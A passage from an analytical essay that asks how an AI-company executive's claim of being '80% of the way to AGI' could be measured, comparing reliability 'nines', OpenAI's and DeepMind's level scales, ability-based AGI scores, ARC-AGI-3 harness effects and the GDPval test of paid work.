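The work required to reach AGI is easy to underestimate because nobody has a complete list of what it involves. An executive said 80% in May and a colleague said 80% in August, and the syndrome could produce that pattern. But the two may have rounded to the same number, and Chen could at least watch finished models at work, which a manager early in a software project can't do.

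Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led work on self-driving software at Tesla, made a related argument, which he called the "march of nines", in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Karpathy argued that each further nine takes about as much work as the last. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in about five years.

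The number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − success rate), so a success rate of 80% is 0.7 nines. A system that needs 99.9%, or three nines, is therefore only 23% of the way there when it first works four times out of five. Chen's 80% was probably not a success rate, but the argument still applies to the charter's requirement that AGI be "highly autonomous", since an unreliable system needs someone to watch it. How many nines a job needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An 80% success rate can be enough for an assistant that drafts memos for a manager to read, but not for one that pays a company's suppliers. METR's chart covers only success rates of 50% and 80%, so it is little help here. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar but hasn't measured it.

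Long tasks make unreliability worse because errors compound. If an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes ten steps in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To complete all ten 80% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 98% of the time.

That calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but agents can often repair the mistakes they notice. Suppose the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once, with the same 80% chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 96%, and it finishes all ten steps 66% of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, it finishes 28% of the time.

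Trying again also helps less if the agent keeps failing for the same reason. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When an AI attempted a task several times, all its attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. More attempts would do little for the tasks an agent always fails, because it would need a new ability to complete them. For work the agent knows how to do, it may get nearly every step right, so the 11% is too pessimistic.

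Agents correct their own work best in programming, where they can run the code and see what breaks. An agent designing a test for METR's researchers had no similar way to find out that the researchers would not want to use it.

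## Counting stages on OpenAI's five levels

Counting stages is another way to arrive at a percentage. In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders shared with staff a list of five levels for tracking progress toward AGI. A company that had reached the fourth level could say it was 80% of the way there.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | holding a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | solving problems at a human level |
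| 3 | Agents | taking actions for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | helping with invention |
| 5 | Organizations | doing a whole organization's work |

These short definitions leave a lot unspecified. They come from a document that Bloomberg reproduced, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeated them. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) adds that a level-two system would solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate working without tools. OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was still at level one but close to level two. According to The Edge Singapore, a level-three agent could spend several days acting for its user, and a level-four system could come up with innovations itself, which is much harder than helping with invention, something a good search engine can do.

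OpenAI regarded the levels as a work in progress. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024), the company wrote on X on July 23, 2024, that it would "share more soon". But it doesn't appear to have published a test for when a model has reached a level.

AGI is not one of the five levels. Goldman asked whether it would come at level four, level five or an unlisted level six. Altman said in January 2025 that some people would call each level AGI, which did not settle the question. According to PYMNTS, he hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding on where we are" and replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI.

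By 2026 OpenAI seems to have stopped using the levels in public. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 21), OpenAI lists three goals, the first of which includes building an automated AI researcher. It states the same aim in *Research acceleration* (2026). In Axios' report on Astra's launch, Brockman discusses whether the model is AGI but doesn't place it on a level.

### Whether Chen was counting levels

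If having no AI counts as 0% and each level adds 20 percentage points, level four is 80%. Altman's expectation that Astra would be the first model to make real inventions sounds like level four, and it appeared in the same TIME article as Chen's estimate. But the connection is only an inference from the arithmetic, since nobody at OpenAI is known to have linked the 80% to the levels.

Brockman's earlier figures are evidence against the idea that the 80% came from counting levels. In April he said "70-80%", but counting five equal levels gives only multiples of 20% unless someone gives credit for part of a level. He testified to 80% on May 4, three months before Altman described Astra as the first real inventor. Brockman could have had an earlier model in mind, but then Astra would not have been the first model at level four. In May OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance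 conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model found the disproof.

Altman's year-end forecast also fits this reading poorly. If AGI means level five, he was expecting OpenAI to go from a system that invents things to one that can do the work of an organization in about four months. He may have had a lower standard, since he considered invention AGI-like. But if AGI begins at level four, a system at that level would be 100% of the way there, not 80%.

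The match is probably a coincidence. The fourth item on any five-item list falls at 80%, and anyone who already knows a round number can easily find a list that fits it.

### Whether Astra reached level four

The levels can still help show what Astra had added by August. The best evidence that it could invent things is a set of ten mathematical results OpenAI published at the start of that month, on problems that had been open for at least a decade. One improves the limits on how densely balls can fill space in high dimensions. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that certain groups (a kind of algebraic structure) could be identified from a more complicated object built from them. A third proves that some groups are non-sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way.

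OpenAI says an internal version of Astra produced the mathematical arguments and that people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Astra also translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The text used to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's earlier model Sol.

Mathematicians' main complaint was about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some of his colleagues found that the key step in the work on non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in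 2016 and 2019. OpenAI originally announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least ten years, but later corrected that wording.

These objections show that the results are less original than OpenAI first suggested, but they don't rule out invention. Human mathematicians also build theorems from other people's ideas, and nobody had put these particular ideas together before. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result on non-sofic groups "creative and at the same time elementary". The missing citations are a failure of scholarship, but scholarship isn't part of OpenAI's definition of level four.

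OpenAI selected these ten results and did not say how many problems Astra had failed to solve. That omission would be serious in a test of reliability, but it matters less here because a system can fail at most problems and still count as an inventor.

A bigger limitation is that all ten results are in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Level four isn't limited to those fields, and a new drug or engine has to work in the physical world, where testing an idea is slow and expensive. Axios reports that Astra set new records on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, but high scores don't show that it can invent things in those fields. So Astra met the weaker version of level four, helping with invention, and the stronger one in mathematics. It was still unclear whether it had reached the stronger version in general.

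### The Navier–Stokes proof and level five

In September OpenAI solved a much more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smoothly moving fluid could break down under them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

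This proof is stronger evidence of invention than the ten earlier results, but Chen could not have based his estimate on it. OpenAI began training the model that found it on August 28, two days after TIME published the 80% figure, and considered that model significantly more capable than Astra.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleges that OpenAI adopted the method he was using with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic after learning of their progress, Scientific American reports. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, though it can't rule out that data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

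If level five only requires a system to match what an organization can produce, the agents also reached it for one kind of organization, a mathematical research institute. There were 10,000 of them, about as many as a large company has employees. They divided a large piece of work among themselves and coordinated it, sending 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, and they solved a problem that every university mathematics department had failed to solve.

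But people did much of what an organization's managers do:

- OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions of each to separate groups of agents.
- When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new solution.
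- The staff later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

The company also decided how much to spend. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the agents' output across all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Descriptions of who solved the problem also vary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary.

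The task was also unusually easy to organize, because it had a fixed goal, a computer could check the answer, and it was over in less than four days. Most organizations have to decide what to work on, keep customers and pay their bills for years, often without knowing whether a decision was right. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski, two OpenAI employees writing in their own names, expect AI to enter companies "beneath, beside, and between us", and they imagine companies that still have people in them. The agent teams of September had some of the abilities that level five calls for, mainly dividing work and combining results on a large scale, but they didn't run themselves.

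### Why levels make a poor percentage

The levels are ordered, but there is no set distance between them. A traveler might divide a trip into packing, driving to the airport, passing security, boarding, and a ten-hour flight. After boarding, the traveler has completed four of the five stages but still has nearly the whole distance to go.

To turn levels into a percentage, each one needs a weight. If w₁ to w₅ are the amounts of work needed for the five levels, then:

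progress at level four = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅)

This gives 80% only if level five takes exactly a fifth of all the work. Nobody has estimated that share, and other reasonable assumptions give very different results for the same system:

| Assumption | Progress at level four |
|---|---|
| Five equal levels, starting from no AI | 80% |
| Equal steps, starting from level one | 75% |
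| AGI is an unlisted sixth level, with equal steps | 67% |
| AGI is level four | 100% |
| Each level takes twice as much work as the one before | 48% |
| Each level takes half as much work as the one before | 97% |

The number of levels is arbitrary too. OpenAI could have split level three into agents that work for an hour and agents that work for days. Innovators would then have been the fifth of six levels, and the same system would be 83% of the way to AGI.

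A second problem is that a model can partly meet a higher level before it fully meets a lower one. Astra proved new theorems, which is level-four work. Level three requires agents that can act for several days, and METR found that recent models complete week-long tasks at a 50% success rate, so they have only partly reached that level. The September proof also blurs the order of the levels, because OpenAI used a huge team of agents (a feature of level five) to produce an invention (level four).

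One remedy is to count a level as reached only when an AI passes the threshold in every area tested. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes this for a different scale of AI autonomy. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and an AI's score for a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. If the threshold is 60 and an AI scores 95, 92, 90 and 40 in four families, it fails the level because of the 40, even though its average is 79.

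If a system must pass each of OpenAI's levels before the next one counts, Astra's theorems would not count toward its level until it was reliable enough as an agent. Under that rule, Astra might be only at level two, or 40%. If the level instead depended on the most advanced thing Astra could do, it would be at level four, or 80%. OpenAI has not said which rule it would use.

### Google DeepMind's levels

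In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a scale called "Levels of AGI" that avoids part of this problem. It rates performance, or depth, separately from generality, or breadth. According to the definitions quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

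The scale starts at level 0, no AI. Level 1, "emerging", included the chatbots of the time. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the thresholds for the higher levels. A "competent" general system, at level 2, performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. An "expert" system, at level 3, reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso", at level 4, reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system, at level 5, outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counted as a narrow virtuoso system, not a general one.

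Separating depth from breadth makes Astra's position easier to describe. It can rank far above most skilled adults in mathematics and much lower in other fields, and no one has to decide whether inventing things comes before or after working as an agent. The levels are also unevenly spaced, with 40 percentile points between competent and expert but only nine between expert and virtuoso.

Reading Chen's 80% as four out of five levels on DeepMind's scale would give an absurd result. A general system at level 4 would match or beat 99% of skilled adults at most tasks, which is more than OpenAI's charter requires for AGI. The charter's definition is closer to level 2, though it covers all kinds of paid work and DeepMind's scale doesn't require physical abilities.

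DeepMind's scale has its own weakness, a coarse measure of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it for offering only two options, "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already added a middle category, "broad", for systems that handle complex tasks in several fields. These finer categories matter for a system at 80%, which is presumably no longer narrow but not yet fully general.

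Google DeepMind has since built on the scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the 2023 levels a first step and says existing tests miss parts of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes starting with a list of the mental abilities an AGI should be able to match.

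## Scoring AI against a list of human abilities

The most explicit published method for putting a percentage on AGI is to list the mental abilities people have, test an AI on each one and add up the results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) used this method to score GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, ten months before Chen gave his estimate. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and Gary Marcus, one of that technology's best-known critics. The paper specifies a start, an end point, a scale and a measurement, so outsiders can say exactly which part they disagree with.

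### From psychological tests to a total

The end point, 100%, is an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Reaching it requires mastering everything on the list, which few people with a college degree have done. Physical skills don't count.

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built it from a century of studies in which they gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten abilities out of the rest. Each is worth ten points:

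| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
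| Long-term memory storage | name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil, recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The ten points for each ability are divided among several narrower skills. In reasoning, an AI can earn four points for finding the rule behind a pattern, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. A person judges which tasks the AI can do, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, which Chen had called "benchmaxing", but it also means that two careful graders can reach different totals,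 so the 57% is less exact than it looks.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Handling images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, added 12 points, including those from working memory tasks that use these skills. Reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing added 17. GPT-5 gained nothing in speed or in either kind of long-term memory.

The two models came out 29 months apart, so the score rose by about one percentage point a month. At that pace, it would have reached around 69% in August 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year of their paper.

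### What an average hides

An AI that has nine of the ten abilities completely and lacks the tenth has an average score of 90%, but its score is 0% if a mind is only as good as its weakest ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the average, though they also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. They acknowledge that an AI could score 90% and still be severely limited by a form of "amnesia" if it had no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

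The geometric mean is a compromise between the two rules. It multiplies the ten scores, written as fractions, and takes the tenth root, so one very low score pulls the result down a lot:

| An AI's ten abilities | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Five at 100%, five at 60% | 80% | 77% | 60% |
| Eight at 100%, two at 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
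| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

If Chen's 80% was an average of this sort, the missing 20% could be a small shortfall in every ability, which more of the same training might fix, or it could be two abilities that nobody yet knows how to build. If 80% was instead the score of the weakest ability, the claim would be far stronger, because long-term memory would have had to go from nothing to nearly complete in a year. That is hard to reconcile with Chen's remark in June that researchers were still trying to get models to carry lessons from one task to the next.

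However, the weakest-link rule would give a deaf adult a score of 0%, because they would get no points for auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence. The geometric mean has the same flaw, and it also changes sharply when one ability's score is near zero. If GPT-5 had scored one point for memory storage, its average would have risen from 57% to 58% and its geometric mean from 0% to 49%.

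A missing ability matters less if other abilities can make up for it. A deaf person can read and sign. An AI without long-term memory can keep a lot of text in its working memory or search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such AI workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. In their view, relying on working memory takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

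### The choice of weights and abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The theory itself doesn't specify any weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the theory's long record of research on people does not extend to the later decisions about weighting the abilities and adapting the tests to machines.

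Some of those decisions are odd if the purpose is to judge how close AI is to doing people's work. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly or telling which of two musical notes is higher. The score also depends on how abilities are grouped. The 16-ability version of the theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

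A more radical choice of weights appears in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws on the same theory to measure how broad a range of human cognitive functions a system can reproduce. It keeps only five areas and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, meaning perception and movement. The other half is the average of four kinds of reasoning:

generality = 0.5 × average of the four reasoning scores + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

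A system with perfect reasoning and no sensorimotor ability gets 50%, and would need a sensorimotor score of 60% to reach 80%. For a claim about AGI in OpenAI's sense, physical ability should probably get less than half the weight, but more than zero because the charter's definition doesn't exclude physical work.

A deeper objection to using human categories is that the theory behind them came from studying how people differ, so it can miss abilities that nearly every adult has to about the same degree. Tests designed for people can also mislead when a machine takes them. Someone who does quick mental arithmetic is often good at other things, but a pocket calculator isn't. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this second problem by testing many narrow skills directly, so a good arithmetic result earns points only for arithmetic.

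Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not measure economically valuable skills or predict automation. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that employers fill most jobs with specialists, not randomly chosen adults. An AI could therefore score 100% on the list and still be worse than the people who do most paid work. The score also does not measure progress toward the self-sustained research that Chen has described. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can do all of AI research and development by itself, and they think it could arrive before or after AGI.

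### Google DeepMind's version

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also starts from a list of ten abilities, but a different one. According to Endigest, a site of AI-written summaries, they are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. This list has no separate entries for general knowledge, reading or mathematics, which supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points on the other list. GPT-5 averaged only 40% on the remaining seven abilities on that list.

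DeepMind also uses a different scale. Researchers would give the same tasks to a representative sample of people and report where the AI falls in the range of human results. This gives a clearer comparison with people than a grader's points do, but it makes an average harder to interpret. In an average of percentiles, going from the 50th to the 60th counts the same as going from the 89th to the 99th, even though the second takes more than four times as much improvement if human results follow a bell curve.

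The framework still needed tests when DeepMind announced it. The company launched a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to have outsiders build them.

### What has improved since GPT-5

In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores. Other results suggest which of the 43 points GPT-5 missed a model like Astra would now earn.

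The most famous advances of 2026, Astra's theorems and the Navier–Stokes proof, could not raise the score, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics and the test covers nothing beyond calculus.

Reasoning has probably improved. GPT-5 lost two points there for finding rules behind patterns and one for adapting to feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the ARC-AGI tests, which are puzzles about unfamiliar rules, as an example of this kind of reasoning. Astra scored 95.0% on the second version, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Vision has probably improved too. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues said made it hard for AI agents to work in complex digital environments. Astra can operate desktop software, which suggests that much of this weakness is gone.

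Evidence on hallucinations, or invented facts, is mixed. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the hallucination rate on a knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis fell from 92% for Astra's predecessor to 51% for Astra. OpenAI's own figure for Astra is 4.2%, but two Stanford researchers complained that the company had published almost no details of that test. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long texts.

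A model without long-term memory storage could still reach 80% by earning 23 of the other 33 points that GPT-5 missed. Whether Astra has such memory depends on whether a grader counts only the model or also the software that keeps notes for it.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3, the third ARC-AGI test, shows how much that software can matter. An AI plays simple two-dimensional games without being told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the AI completes and how many moves it needs compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public.

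In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The following month, the chipmaker NVIDIA reported a score of 100% with the same model. NVIDIA ran it inside AVO, an agent system that stores what the model has learned and redirects it when it gets stuck. AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games.

NVIDIA cautions that the rise from 30% to 100% doesn't measure what AVO contributed, because the model's reasoning setting and the games changed along with the software. ARC Prize's verified scores come from a semi-private set of 55 games that developers can't study beforehand. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the nonprofit, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, does not consider public-set scores a valid measure of progress because developers can tune their systems to the games. ARC Prize says the public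 games are harder than the semi-private ones, so its objection is not that they are too easy.

Chollet has a separate rule for software that rejects anything developers custom-make for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. AVO falls between the two. NVIDIA first used it to speed up code for its chips, but for the games it gave AVO an interface that borrowed ideas from another team's ARC-AGI-3 system.

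OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the same public games under two conditions. ARC Prize's standard software cut off the oldest part of the history when it grew too long and deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It scored 13.3%. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and summarized the older history, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text.

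ARC Prize then tested Astra with both setups on the semi-private games, which removes the concern about tuning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software at the highest reasoning setting. With OpenAI's settings, Astra scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting and 99.9% at a slightly lower one. The widely reported comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% therefore mixes the two setups. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months.

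The two Astra scores differ mainly because of memory. Under the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "systems", and a company that sells a model together with memory software can reasonably count both. On that view, 99.9% is the more relevant figure for Chen's claim.

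AVO is also some evidence that memory workarounds can hold up over long periods. In its earlier work on NVIDIA's chips, it ran for seven days, tried more than 500 approaches and used stored results to continue where it had left off. But AVO could test every change in that work by running the code, so the work doesn't show that an agent could spend a week learning how a particular office works and remember it the next month.

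A percentage on ARC-AGI-3 isn't a percentage of ordinary human ability either. Each level is scored against the median player who finished it, so people who give up or take more moves score lower. Groups of people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public set, so an AI that scored 80% would be well above average.

By November 20, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list gives Astra 99.95% rather than 62.7%, so these top scores probably also come from setups with the companies' own memory features. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more moves than people, even in games they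 solved.

ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it did not call Astra AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

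## Measuring the share of paid work AI can do

A percentage based on OpenAI's charter would be AI's share of economically valuable work, and researchers could count that work in tasks, occupations, hours or wages. Take an imaginary economy of 100 people in three occupations, all working the same hours:

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly pay | Tasks AI does better than people | Share of hours those tasks take |
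|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 10 | $80 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Office clerks | 30 | $20 | 9 of 10 | 70% |
| Care aides | 60 | $20 | 5 of 10 | 15% |

AI beats the care aides at five desk tasks, such as scheduling visits and writing up notes, but these take up little of their day. The same system gets four different percentages:

| Measure | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 24 of 30 | 80% |
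| Occupations in which AI is better at every task | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Hours | 10 + 21 + 9 of 100 | 40% |
| Wages | $1,400 of $2,600 per hour | 54% |

If "most" work means more than half, this system is already AGI when work is measured by tasks or wages, but not when it is measured by occupations or hours. If AGI begins at half of all hours, a system that can do 40% of them is 80% of the way there, which is a second way to get 80%. A system that could do 80% of paid work would be well past the charter's threshold.

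Whether to count occupations or tasks matters just as much with real data. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, matches 29 AI benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations. The benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations (23%) but only 924 of 18,797 tasks (5%), because an occupation counts as covered if just one of its tasks is well tested. These figures measure what researchers have tested, not what AI can do. Any percentage for the whole economy therefore extrapolates from a small and uneven sample, which includes 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice.

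### How GDPval works

OpenAI has its own test of paid work, called GDPval after gross domestic product (GDP). *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned real pieces of their work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and the product the professional delivered, such as a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a manufacturing diagram. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

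For the main results, the researchers used 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Another professional from the same occupation reads the request, looks at the human's product and the AI's without labels, and ranks them. Grading one comparison takes more than an hour. The headline figure is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = (AI wins + ties) ÷ all comparisons

The comparisons are not perfectly blind, because graders can recognize a model by its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so for many tasks it is unsettled whose work is better.

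### From 39% to 85%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in the 2025 launch results, at 47.6%. An OpenAI model had overtaken it by December, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gave a rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gives 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 on April 23.

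OpenAI did not give a win-or-tie rate for its next two major models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed only Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, from a variant of the test called GDPval-AA. Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, was 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which under the standard Elo formula means graders would prefer Sol's work about 81% of the time. That figure compares two models, not a model with people, but it suggests that the win-or-tie rate of OpenAI's best model against people was above 85% by August. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains no GDPval result.

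GDPval scores were close to 80% when Chen spoke, but probably not close enough to be the source of his figure. An executive quoting GDPval in August would have said 85% or 90%. Brockman's April estimate of "70-80%" doesn't match GDPval either, since GPT-5.4 had reached 83% the month before.

### What an 80% win-or-tie rate leaves out

Even a perfect score on GDPval would be direct evidence about less than a third of US paid work, measured by wages. The 44 occupations it covers earn about $3 trillion a year, out of more than $10 trillion in total US wages. GDPval also leaves out the physical tasks within those occupations, and work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people.

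Like METR's tasks, GDPval's are clearer than most real assignments. The request contains all the context the AI needs, the AI hands in its work only once, and no client changes the brief halfway through. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Working out what an assignment involves is part of the job, and in the full-length requests someone else has already done it for the AI.

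The charter requires AI to outperform people, so on a strict reading ties don't count. GPT-5.2 clearly beat professionals in 49.8% of the comparisons and tied with them in another 21.1%, which together make up its 70.9%.

A more generous standard is also defensible, since work can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough. Other professionals reviewed a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of its products in that sample bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, which covers mistakes like a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost 61% of all comparisons, so about 18% of all its products were unfit for use. That leaves about 82% that were usable, compared with 39% that were at least as good as an expert's.

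Somebody still has to find the unusable 18%. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate how long a task takes if an expert checks the AI's product and redoes it when it falls short:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time an expert needs to review its product, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time an expert needs to do the task alone. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as an expert, but with checking and repairs the task got done only 1.12 times as fast. Using GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% in the same formula, and leaving out the model's own time, gives a speedup of about 2.4 times. Even if a model never lost, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each task, so the speedup could not exceed 3.7 times unless people checked less.

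### The Remote Labor Index

Another test of paid work gives much lower percentages. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI whole freelance projects to measure how much remote work it can automate. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed the test with the data company Scale AI. The test has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects took a person a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, according to Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026) ("The big ranking of AI workers"), a Chinese news article.

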